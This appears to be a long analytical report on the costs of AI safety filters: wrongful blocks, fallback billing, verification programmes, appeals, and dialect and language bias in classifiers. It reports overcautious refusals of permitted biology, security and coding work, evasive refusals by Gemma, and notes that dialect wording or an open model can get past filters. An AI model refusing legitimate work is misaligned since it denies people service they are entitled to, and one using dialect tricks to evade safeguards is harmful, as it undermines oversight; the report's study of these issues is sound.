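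Someone also has to maintain this code as providers change their signals. In *llm-anthropic 0.28*, Willison (2026) announced a separate error for Claude's refusals in a free library that connects Willison's command-line tool to Anthropic's models. This saves developers who use the library some work, but neither they nor the provider necessarily pay for it.

When a conversation moves to a weaker model, it loses private reasoning as well as cached text. Fable 5.2 writes out this reasoning as it works and can refer back to it later, but no Opus model can read it. The new model still has the conversation and any tool results. Anthropic tells developers to expect the first turn after the switch to cost more and take longer. If Fable 5.2 has spent an hour ruling out causes of a software bug, Opus may have to investigate some of them again.

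The deployer may have to pay for the same research twice. If an agent searches the web 100 times before a filter stops its answer, those searches cost $1 at Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000. Anthropic normally lets the fallback model continue from where the answer stopped. But if the deployer wrote its own retry code and required the answer in a fixed format, the retry may have to start over, and the deployer pays another $1 to repeat the searches. Anthropic advises developers to show this cost to whoever made the request instead of retrying silently.

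Batch work has no built-in fallback, so the clinic in the earlier example would have to find the five blocked patient letters among 10,000 results and send them to another model. Processing the letters again would cost almost nothing, even if the clinic needed them urgently and had to give up the 50% batch discount. Most of the expense would be the time someone spends finding and resubmitting them.

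A day of engineering can cost more than years of charges for blocked requests. If an engineer costs the deployer $500 a day, one day's work on fallback costs as much as about 2,300 blocked biology questions at an extra 22 cents each. A large deployer can spread that expense over millions of requests, but a two-person company has to write much the same code for a few thousand.

Anthropic's safeguards also burden deployers whose requests never get blocked. The company normally keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, which some organisations can't accept. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have meant handing over its secret questions. A later arrangement that keeps logs on a customer's own systems should help, but it takes work to set up.

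When a block reaches a customer, the deployer usually gets the complaint. Support staff then have to explain a decision they didn't make and can't examine, and some customers will leave before anyone explains it.

### Time and lost work for end users

Even when fallback to another model works, the end user waits longer. Anthropic notes that the time to the first word of the answer includes the time the first model spent on the blocked attempt.

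The clearest individual case comes from public health, and The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* also covered it. The disease modeller Mike Famulare's sessions switched to Opus 4.8 after little more than a greeting, so rewording couldn't help. Famulare effectively lost access to the model most suited to the work and also had to spend time investigating and reporting the fault. This is one person's account from the week of the launch, so it doesn't show how often the filter failed this badly.

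In medicine, the broad filter affected patients and clinicians as well as researchers. Until the August update, people who asked Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results often got an answer from a weaker model. Many of those answers were probably just as good, since Opus 4.8 can explain an ordinary blood test. The loss is probably greater in drug development, where researchers want the strongest model for work that weaker models do badly.

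Security professionals face a similar problem. Fable models may help with routine cybersecurity work, but Anthropic tells users to "expect high fallback rates". A tester who knows this can start with another model and avoid a wasted attempt, but someone who does security work only occasionally is more likely to find out halfway through a job.

Programmers also lost time when the stricter filter that Anthropic added in July interrupted ordinary coding and debugging. Lost time probably costs far more than tokens. If a block takes five minutes from a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, the user loses $2.50, more than 11 times the extra 22 cents for the blocked biology question. The loss may be only a few seconds if a visible fallback gives a good answer immediately, but it could be the whole value of the work if the user abandons the task.

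### Refunds and compensation

Under Anthropic's billing rules, the closest thing to compensation is a credit for the lost cache. It covers part of the cost of switching models, but not the lost time or work.

Claude subscribers can buy usage credits to continue after reaching their plan's limit. Anthropic doesn't refund used credits except in cases of fraud or where local law requires it, and it doesn't list wrongful blocks as an exception. Users can report these blocks through the app, and Anthropic says the reports help it narrow the filters, so reporting mostly benefits future users.

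Large customers sometimes negotiate a service-level agreement, a contract that promises a certain standard of service and may refund money if the provider falls short. An agreement that counts only server errors offers little protection against wrongful blocks, because a blocked request on the Claude API returns a success code. A filter could block every biology question from a medical publisher for a month without lowering the measured reliability. To be protected, the publisher would need a clause covering wrongful blocks and an agreed way to decide which blocks were wrongful.

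The deployer's customers may fare better, because the deployer can refund them or give them a free month. But the deployer would pay for that itself unless its contract with the provider covered the loss.

### What the provider pays

Providers pay for the computing the filters use and for the staff who build and correct them. The computing has become cheap, but staff time is harder to cut.

Anthropic also loses revenue on some blocks and gains it on others. In the 50,000-token example, it receives 48 cents when Fable 5.2 answers, 30 cents when the cybersecurity filter blocks the question at the start, and 70 cents when the biology filter does. The extra 22 cents from a wrongful biology block may not be profit, since Anthropic may have to run two models, and losing one frustrated customer could cost it far more. The company also cut biology fallbacks sharply before it resumed charging for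 them, but the charge removes one financial reason to fix the remaining errors.

The charge also changes who pays for running the filter. If Anthropic doesn't charge for a block, it has to recover the cost through its general prices, so all its customers contribute a little. If it does charge, the blocked user pays, or the deployer pays and may pass the cost on. In biology, some of the cost of protecting the public therefore shifts from customers in general to those who work on the restricted subject.

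Lost sales are probably the provider's largest cost, though the public evidence is indirect. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this approach could become the standard way to release a model, since greater intelligence alone was no longer enough. Anthropic's response suggests that customers care about its filters, but neither source gives the number who left.

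### What the public gains

These losses have to be weighed against the harm that the filters prevent. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. If both claims are right, a filter that reliably stops such requests protects a very large number of people.

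A filter can justify ordinary inconvenience by slightly reducing the risk of a very damaging attack. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a provider wrongly blocks 10 million requests a year, and each block costs the user and deployer a total of $3 in time and money, or $30 million overall. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the filter would break even by reducing the yearly chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.07%. The people whose requests were blocked and the businesses that serve them would bear the $30 million, while everyone who might have been a victim would share the benefit.

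The $3 figure leaves out the most serious losses. If the filter delays one valuable drug by a few months, patients could lose more than all 10 million users lose in wasted time.

A filter's benefit also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the work the July filter blocked, the filter did little to protect the public, while it still blocked programmers' legitimate requests. The case for the biology filter is stronger if Anthropic is right about what Fable 5 can do and attackers can't get the same help from another model.

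## Can a wrongly blocked customer get a human decision?

Usually not about the blocked request itself. Providers employ people who review complaints, accounts and applications, but none of those reviews exists to answer the question that the filter stopped. Four quite different things go by the name "escalation":

| Route | Who decides | How fast | Does the original request get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
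| Feedback button | Nobody rules on the single case; the provider uses reports to improve the filter | No set time | No |
| Appeal against a ban | The provider's staff | No published target at Anthropic | No, but the user gets the account back and can ask again |
| Advance vetting for looser filters | The provider, sometimes with the US government | Two days to more than two weeks at Anthropic | Only if the user sends it again after approval |
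| Handover to a deployer's staff | The deployer's employee | Minutes, if somebody is on duty | Yes, if the employee knows the answer |

### Feedback and appeals

Anthropic uses the reports that Fable users send through the "Send feedback" button to improve the filters, but it doesn't offer to rule on individual requests. A biology teacher who reports a block and needs an answer that day still has to use the fallback model or reword the question.

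An appeal against an account ban reaches a person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* directs banned users to a form so that the company's Safeguards team can investigate. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes a privacy policy change due to take effect on 8 July 2026. Under the change, people whose accounts Anthropic flags for possible fraud may get a chance to appeal by proving their identity, instead of losing access immediately. A successful appeal of either kind restores the account but doesn't change the filter, so the same question may be blocked again.

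OpenAI comes closer to offering an appeal against a single block, at least for members of Daybreak, its verification programme for security work. It invites them to contact Support when a filter stops a clearly defensive request. They are asked to give the exact error, the request ID, the time and a short redacted description of the task, but not to send exploit targets or confidential data belonging to others unless asked. This is sensible, but the person reading the complaint may lack the details that would show whether the work was legitimate.

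OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification for the programme or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported being rejected despite passing the identity check. (Trusted Access for Cyber is the programme's older name, and Persona is a company that checks identity documents.) Support replied that it had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same researcher instantly.

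Neither Anthropic's page on appeals nor OpenAI's page on Daybreak problems gives a reversal rate, which would show how often reviewers side with the customer.

### The case for vetting

The same cybersecurity request can come from a defender or an attacker, so Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Vetting gives the provider information about the sender that the request doesn't contain.

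The threshold rule shows how much that information can help. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to check whether a published exploit works against a particular server, and 50 of them are attackers. Each request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so a filter that blocks anything above 0.1% blocks them all, including 9,950 legitimate requests. The provider then vets applicants and approves 6,000 of the legitimate users, along with three attackers who have convincing documents. The chance of harm among approved users is about 0.05%, so the filter can let their requests through.

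But 3,950 legitimate users and 47 attackers remain outside the programme, and the chance of harm in that group has risen to about 1.2%. Vetting makes everyone who stays outside look more suspicious, including people who just don't have a passport. A provider that follows the rule then has even less reason to loosen the filter for this group.

Identity checks also can't reveal what someone intends to do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that they won't prevent all misuse and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards. The checks probably deter some attackers by making them easier to trace, and a provider can remove a member who breaks the rules.

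### What the programmes require and unlock

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access, and OpenAI has two. This table leaves out Anthropic's highest level.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Organisations on an enterprise plan or the API | Adults on an eligible paid plan, and organisations | Organisations only |
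| Identity and evidence | Photo ID, perhaps a selfie; organisations add registration details | The same, plus proof of professional testing work | Identity check and a hardware security key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | A separate review for organisations |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None given | None given |
| Work it supports | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems, writing exploits | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches | Advanced authorised security tests and vulnerability research |
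| Models with looser safeguards | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, including Mythos 5.2 | The same | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and a specialised cybersecurity model |

Anthropic's highest level, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. The company reviews those applications with the US government and sets no target time for completing the review.

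An approved individual gets much more from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue loosens safeguards for individuals only on older models, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count.

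Approved customers may still have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic warns members that its filters may stop permitted work, and its looser settings apply only to cybersecurity. OpenAI's looser settings are off by default, and its models may refuse even when they are on. Neither company's programme page gives the share of applicants it approves, so an applicant can't tell whether rejection is common.

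Biologists have a newer route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic describes as giving professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". But the help page that Fable users reach after a block directs security staff to the cybersecurity programme and tells biologists to watch for news of a future scheme, so a virologist who relies on it could miss the life sciences programme.

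### Privacy and waiting

Anthropic normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Other members may eventually qualify to keep logs on their own systems.

People review some of what members send, but to look for misuse. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated safety flags. Members do accept closer surveillance, but many of the filters remain, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) overstates the exchange when it says they get models without their filters. OpenAI treats data retention separately, so joining Daybreak doesn't change a customer's existing retention settings.

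Members also submit identity documents. Persona holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic, whose staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them for training or marketing. Those limits help, but a leak of passport scans would still harm applicants, who submitted them only to do ordinary work.

The wait matters most in an emergency. Anthropic's current two-day target for Defense Access is shorter than the seven business days it aimed for in October, but two days is still a long time for somebody whose server is under attack. A company that expects to need the looser filters should apply before anything goes wrong, but an engineer who has never been blocked has little reason to think of it. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

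### An engineer blocked while fixing a flaw

A senior product engineer complained about an AI safeguard in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026). The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguard stopped the work.

The engineer considered applying for verification but objected to the wait, the requirement to show a passport or ID card, the loss of data-retention exemptions and the possibility of rejection. They turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weights model (one that anybody can download and run) hosted in the EU. The model demonstrated the flaw, helped to fix it and confirmed that the fix worked.

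By Anthropic's description, the engineer shouldn't have needed verification to make the fix, because users can patch known issues with the ordinary models. But the programme page lists "validating exploits" among the tasks that may need approval, and the engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against the service. A normal repair can involve both tasks, since trying the attack is often the best way to learn whether a patch works. It isn't clear from the post which step set off the filter.

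One of the complaints is partly wrong, because an organisation with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption. The engineer mainly argues that criminals don't apply for approval and can use models without safeguards. That seems right for this flaw, since an open model could do the whole job, but the argument is weaker for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

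### Who has trouble getting verified

Large security companies can usually produce the evidence Anthropic wants for Red Team Access, such as a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small testing firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A firm that registered less than a year ago or has only one tester can't qualify by this route.

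Freelancers can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Work for clients needs another approval. So if a shop hires a freelancer to test its website, the programme may exclude both the task and the customer.

Students can't use their student cards as identification with Anthropic, and OpenAI rejects anyone under 18. A university can apply to Anthropic's programme as an organisation, which may be easier than each student applying alone. In Anthropic's similar team plan for scientists, the head of a laboratory gets verified and then adds the other researchers. This works well for students whose supervisors are willing to do the paperwork.

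Anthropic also rejects photocopies, expired documents, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs. Someone waiting for a replacement card may have no acceptable document for weeks. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the country it operates in or because it mainly serves the military, intelligence agencies or police. Some of these exclusions have good reasons, such as the risk that a government could force a member to share its access, but they still leave honest people with the stricter filter.

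Even people with the right documents can fail verification. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi reported that OpenAI's check kept failing on a national ID and passport, despite a certificate for finding flaws in authorised systems. Another user in the same thread had trouble on Windows and Android but none on an iPhone. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost approval after leaving an eligible paid plan, bought the Pro plan to get it back, and then couldn't pass verification. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common such faults are. But OpenAI has admitted to a technical problem in its checks. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected members, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

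The programmes do least for people who use a deployer's product. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in customer-facing products and refers companies that want this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not yet for products such as chatbots, where they can. A security analyst can therefore pass all of Anthropic's checks and still face the ordinary filter when using another company's chatbot.

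### Handover to a deployer's staff

The deployer's staff may be the only people who can help those customers. If the hardware shop's chatbot stops halfway through its advice on mouse droppings, an employee can take over the conversation and finish the answer. The employee doesn't need the provider's permission, because the filter controls only what the model can do.

A wrongly blocked customer can get a human decision only if the deployer has built a handover to a person. The software receives a signal from the provider that a filter stopped the request, but that signal doesn't alert anyone. The deployer has to make the block trigger the handover, or at least show a button that the customer can press to start it.

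Human review costs much more than an automatic fallback because it takes staff time. In the earlier app, the filter blocks 0.26% of 100,000 monthly requests, or 260. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each, the deployer pays about $1,300 a month. Sending them to Opus 5 added about $57. It makes sense to try the other model first and use staff only when it also fails. A bank or clinic has more reason to pay for staff than a free study app, which may have nobody on duty.

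The employee may not be able to resolve the complaint either. A deployer can loosen its own filter, but if the provider's filter blocked the request, the employee can only answer from personal knowledge or pass the complaint on. The employee's own answer is enough for the question about mouse droppings, but it won't help someone who needed the model to analyse 200 pages of code.

How a blocked customer is handed over to an employee determines who can get a human decision. A message that says only "please call us" doesn't help a deaf customer who can't use a voice call, or someone whose speech the employee can't understand. A handover within the same chat avoids this and lets the employee read the earlier messages, so the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again. The chat still needs a generous time limit, because a customer who types slowly can be disconnected before finishing a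 reply.

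## Are speakers of English dialects blocked more often?

Some filters block dialect speakers more often, but others don't. In a 2026 test, one image filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English, a variety influenced by Spanish, nearly three times as often as the same prompts in standard American English. It flagged prompts in Jamaican English about half as often. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed more of the harmful ones.

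A dialect has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and all three can show up in writing. Most of the research is on African American English. Many African Americans don't use it, or use it only in some settings, and some people who use it aren't African American. Testing a filter on the dialect therefore gives only a rough measure of how the filter treats Black users.

### How labels carried bias into classifiers

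The early evidence comes from classifiers that detect hate speech on social media. Developers pay people to label tweets as offensive or harmless, then train the classifier to reproduce those labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets and found that, in both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

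They then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller one wrongly marked 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. It also missed 1.1% of the offensive or hateful tweets in African American English, compared with 7.9% of those in the English typical of white users, so in effect it applied a lower threshold to tweets in African American English.

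The 46.3% would not hold for ordinary tweets, because the developers of that collection searched for terms from a hate speech database, and about 77% of the tweets they gathered were labeled "offensive". The gap was smaller in a separate set of tweets from people who had reported their own race. There, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if its author was African American.

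Sap and colleagues also tested whether the labels were part of the problem. They asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When other workers saw a note identifying the dialect, the share fell to 33.1%. Some of the original labels therefore probably came from people who didn't know how speakers of the dialect use certain words. Prejudice may also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a later finding that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

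*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar pattern with five datasets. One classifier marked 17.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive and 6.5% of those in white-aligned English. These are block rates, not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets as abusive or harmless.

Part of that gap came from vocabulary. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually, the same classifier marked 57.8% of those in African American English and 64.5% of those in white-aligned English as hate speech.

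### Three image filters and five dialects

Those classifiers judged tweets, but *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for requests to AI image generators. The researchers started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,400 were harmless descriptions based on photo captions, and 2,216 were harmful, on subjects such as gore, drug crime and pornography. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singapore English (Singlish), producing another 23,080.

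They ran all the prompts through three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier. LatentGuard compares a numerical representation of the prompt with those of known harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation service scores text for several categories of harm.

| Version of the prompts | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
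|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

Each dialect prompt is paired with a standard version meant to describe the same picture, so a gap between two rows can't arise because one group asks for riskier pictures. Riskier content was a possible explanation for some of the differences between tweets.

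NSFW-T's false-positive rate rose from 15.58% in standard English to 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. It wrongly flagged 1,050 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in Chicano English, compared with 374 in standard English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English. The average over the five dialects, about 24%, describes none of them well except perhaps Singlish.

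Kim and colleagues emphasise that LatentGuard flagged more of the harmful prompts in most dialects. But it also flagged harmless prompts, the ones that matter for wrongful blocks, about twice as often in African American English and Singlish as in standard English.

OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each version. It caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect, with the largest drop for Jamaican English, and it also caught fewer in Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic than in standard German and Arabic. Kim and colleagues describe the filters as less protective of dialect speakers. That would be true of a harassment filter, since missing abuse in Jamaican English leaves Jamaicans exposed to it. With an image generator, the person who typed the harmful prompt usually wants the picture, so any harm is more likely to fall on the people it depicts or on the public.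 Anyone can also write in a dialect to get past the filter.

NSFW-T has the largest gaps, but it is weak evidence about commercial products. It wrongly flagged about one in six harmless prompts even in standard English, which would drive most customers away. OpenAI's service is probably closer to what a deployer would use, and its gap in wrongful blocks was close to zero.

Some image safeguards change the picture instead of blocking the prompt. PromptGuard, for example, adds a learned safety instruction to every prompt. With it on, the picture moved noticeably further from the request for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and for 40% to 50% in the five dialects. These included Indian English, which the text filters had treated much like standard English. The measure is rough, because a change of style or layout can also move a picture away from the request. Still, a user who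 gets a garbled picture has been poorly served, and a count of blocked prompts would miss this.

### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter could flag dialect prompts only because it handles unusual text badly. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt. They adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled prompt differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a text encoder (a model that turns text into numbers). If unfamiliar text were the whole problem, the typos should have caused about as many extra flags as the dialect did.

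Typos caused almost none of the increase in NSFW-T's false positives. Prompts in Chicano English raised the filter's false-positive rate by 28.2 percentage points, while the matching typos lowered it by 0.1. In one example, the filter gave a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard a score of 0.05 out of 1 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

African American English, by contrast, raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 4.3 points, and the matching typos raised it by 3.1, so most of the extra flags could come from a general weakness with unusual text. The cause matters for fixing the filter, but the harm to a user whose prompt is blocked is the same either way.

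The typo test doesn't separate dialect from slang. In the skateboard example, GPT-5.4 turned a "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff". The filter may have reacted to the word "sick", which many skateboarders who speak standard English would also use.

### Training on more varied text

Kim and colleagues then trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts, varying the share in dialect while keeping the total number constant. The table shows the average difference in false-positive rate between each dialect and standard English.

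| Share of training prompts in standard English | Average gap in false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | 5.24 points |
| 99% | 0.12 points |
| One sixth, with an equal share for each dialect | 0.00 points |

By this test, the remedy needs very little dialect data. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 40 prompts in dialect, or eight per dialect. When 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, showing them to the classifier more often during training reduced the average gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. A more complex method, which focuses on whichever group the classifier handles worst, reduced it to 2.93. Results varied so much between training runs that neither improvement is certain.

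I doubt 40 prompts would fix a real filter. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training prompts and the test prompts, so the classifier only had to learn one model's version of each dialect. The classifier also reached nearly 100% accuracy, which suggests the harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart. Real requests are messier and won't keep repeating the same few spellings.

An earlier attempt on hate speech classifiers achieved much less. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a training method that discourages the classifier from using information about dialect. The method reduced the false-positive rate for African American English by 2.2 to 3.2 percent. Adding examples seems more promising, provided that the people who label them understand the dialect. Otherwise the new examples could repeat the problem from 2019.

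### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared two ways a user might reveal their background to a model. They gave two open-weights models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the openings of about 2,200 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, with an instruction to write a one-sentence response. In some versions the user first stated a race or nationality, and in others the instruction was in dialect. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone.

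| How the request was worded | Refusals out of 2,201 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 100 | 4.5% |
| Instruction in African American English | 119 | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |
| User says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| User says he is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |

Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", and their statistical model puts the chance of a refusal near zero when the instruction is in dialect. That is far below the rates for users who stated an identity, but it is misleading as a comparison with ordinary users. Gemma refused slightly more requests in African American English than in plain standard English, and Singlish was the only dialect in which it refused fewer.

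Most of the increase for Black users also came from adding a biography. Every version that stated an identity also gave the user's job as sales executive, and the White version had more than four times as many refusals as the version without a biography. The difference between the Black and White versions, about eight refusals per 100 requests, is better evidence of bias because those requests differed by only one word.

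About 98% of these "refusals" were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and only 38 of the 1,743 openly declined, so most were not safety decisions in the usual sense. Haq and Saldías argue that a user who has to answer a needless question has still been denied the service, and that a real need for clarification would not depend on the user's race. Both points seem right. But the evasions may have come from Gemma's difficulty with half-finished sentences rather than from caution about race, in which case changing its safety training might not help.

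The study didn't test a runtime filter. Haq and Saldías ran the models on their own computers to avoid commercial services with hidden moderation. They also put only the instruction in dialect, with one fixed wording per dialect, and left the Wikipedia text in standard English, so a filter applied to the whole request would have processed mostly standard English. Somebody who writes a long question in dialect could get a quite different result.

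### Why the results point in different directions

The studies can all be right, because filters learn different things from different training examples. In 2019, one collection contained many tweets in African American English because its developers had searched for words common in the dialect, and labellers then marked many of those tweets as offensive. A classifier trained on them learned to treat the dialect as a sign of offensive language. A filter trained on very little dialect could mistake casual wording for something sexual, or miss a harmful request because the words are unfamiliar. This would explain why NSFW-T and OpenAI's service erred in opposite directions, though Kim and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's training data.

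Naming a group can trigger a filter even in standard English. Davidson and colleagues describe earlier research in which Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man", apparently because its training examples often used "gay" as an insult. Words for disabilities can have a similar effect. Few people begin a request by stating their race, but Haq and Saldías point out that assistants increasingly remember facts about their users. If an assistant remembers one mention of race, that mention could affect many later requests without the user knowing.

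The size of the problem also depends on the filter's overall error rate. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of harmless requests in standard English and 0.1% in a dialect. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year in the dialect would have about one blocked each year instead of one every two years. That is unfair, but a person could easily miss it. A filter like NSFW-T would block almost half of the harmless requests from someone who writes in Chicano English, and that person would probably give up on the product.

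None of these studies tested dialect on the biology or cybersecurity filters that caused most of the trouble with Fable 5. Technical questions contain many specialist terms in any dialect, so the gap could be smaller for these filters. It could also be larger, since unusual spelling might look a little like the ciphers that some of Anthropic's filters block.

### Machine-made dialect and real speakers

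GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts in the image-filter audit, and no native speakers checked them. To test whether the rewriting had changed the meaning, Kim and colleagues had a different model translate each dialect prompt back into standard English. An automated judge found that 98.5% of the translations had the same content as the original prompts. This makes it unlikely that the dialect versions described riskier pictures, but the test doesn't show that anyone would write that way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their prompts represent any community.

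*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) advises against using language models to write dialect because the models exaggerate its features. If GPT-5.4 exaggerated them, the audit probably overstates the gap for people who write with only a few features of a dialect. The audit could also miss problems caused by things real speakers do, such as switching between dialects in one message.

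Real tweets avoid the exaggeration but have other faults. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a paid online worker. The models rated the dialect versions as less intelligent and more aggressive, especially when given both versions together. But Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had often removed swear words and made the tweets more formal, so some of the difference in ratings may come from swearing. The experiment also doesn't measure how often legitimate requests are blocked, because the models rated tweets instead of answering requests.

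In the best test, dialect speakers would write their own requests to a deployed assistant, and researchers would count the wrongful blocks. No published test of this kind has turned up. The nearest is Harvey and colleagues' audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which they questioned by hand through the Amazon app. They put their prompts into dialect with a tool that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, and speakers had checked the tool's output for most of the dialects. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in dialect, especially when they also contained typos. For example, it gave the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but offered links to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

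That customer was never blocked, so the failure would not appear in a false-positive rate. Harvey and colleagues say recruiting speakers is the ideal method but may cost too much for outside researchers. A provider could afford it more easily and could also check which of its filters acted on each request.

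## Are non-native speakers and users of other languages blocked more often?

Some filters block far more harmless requests in certain languages than in English. One open filter flagged 16% of harmless prompts in English and 61% in what was probably Hindi. Other filters flag harmless prompts at about the same rate in every language, and some flag fewer in a language because they handle it so badly that they also miss harmful ones. Almost nobody has measured how often filters block people who write in English as a second language.

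### A filter that flags most harmless Hindi and Thai

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an input filter that anybody can download. It comes in two sizes, and these are the results for the larger one, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| European languages other than English | 12.7% | 1.3% |
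| English | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian (probably Thai alone) | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic (probably Hindi alone) | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The filter flagged harmless prompts more than three times as often in the last two language groups as in English, and it also missed far more harmful ones. Both errors rose, so a stricter threshold can't explain the gap. The filter must be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in these languages.

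The prompts seem to come from PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages. It combines human-checked translations of an English safety dataset with real conversations in several languages. Hindi is its only Indic language, and Thai is its only Southeast Asian one. Astroware calls the breakdown by language an internal test, but the published averages are exactly what those 17 languages would give. The two high rates therefore probably describe Hindi and Thai and give little information about Bengali or Vietnamese.

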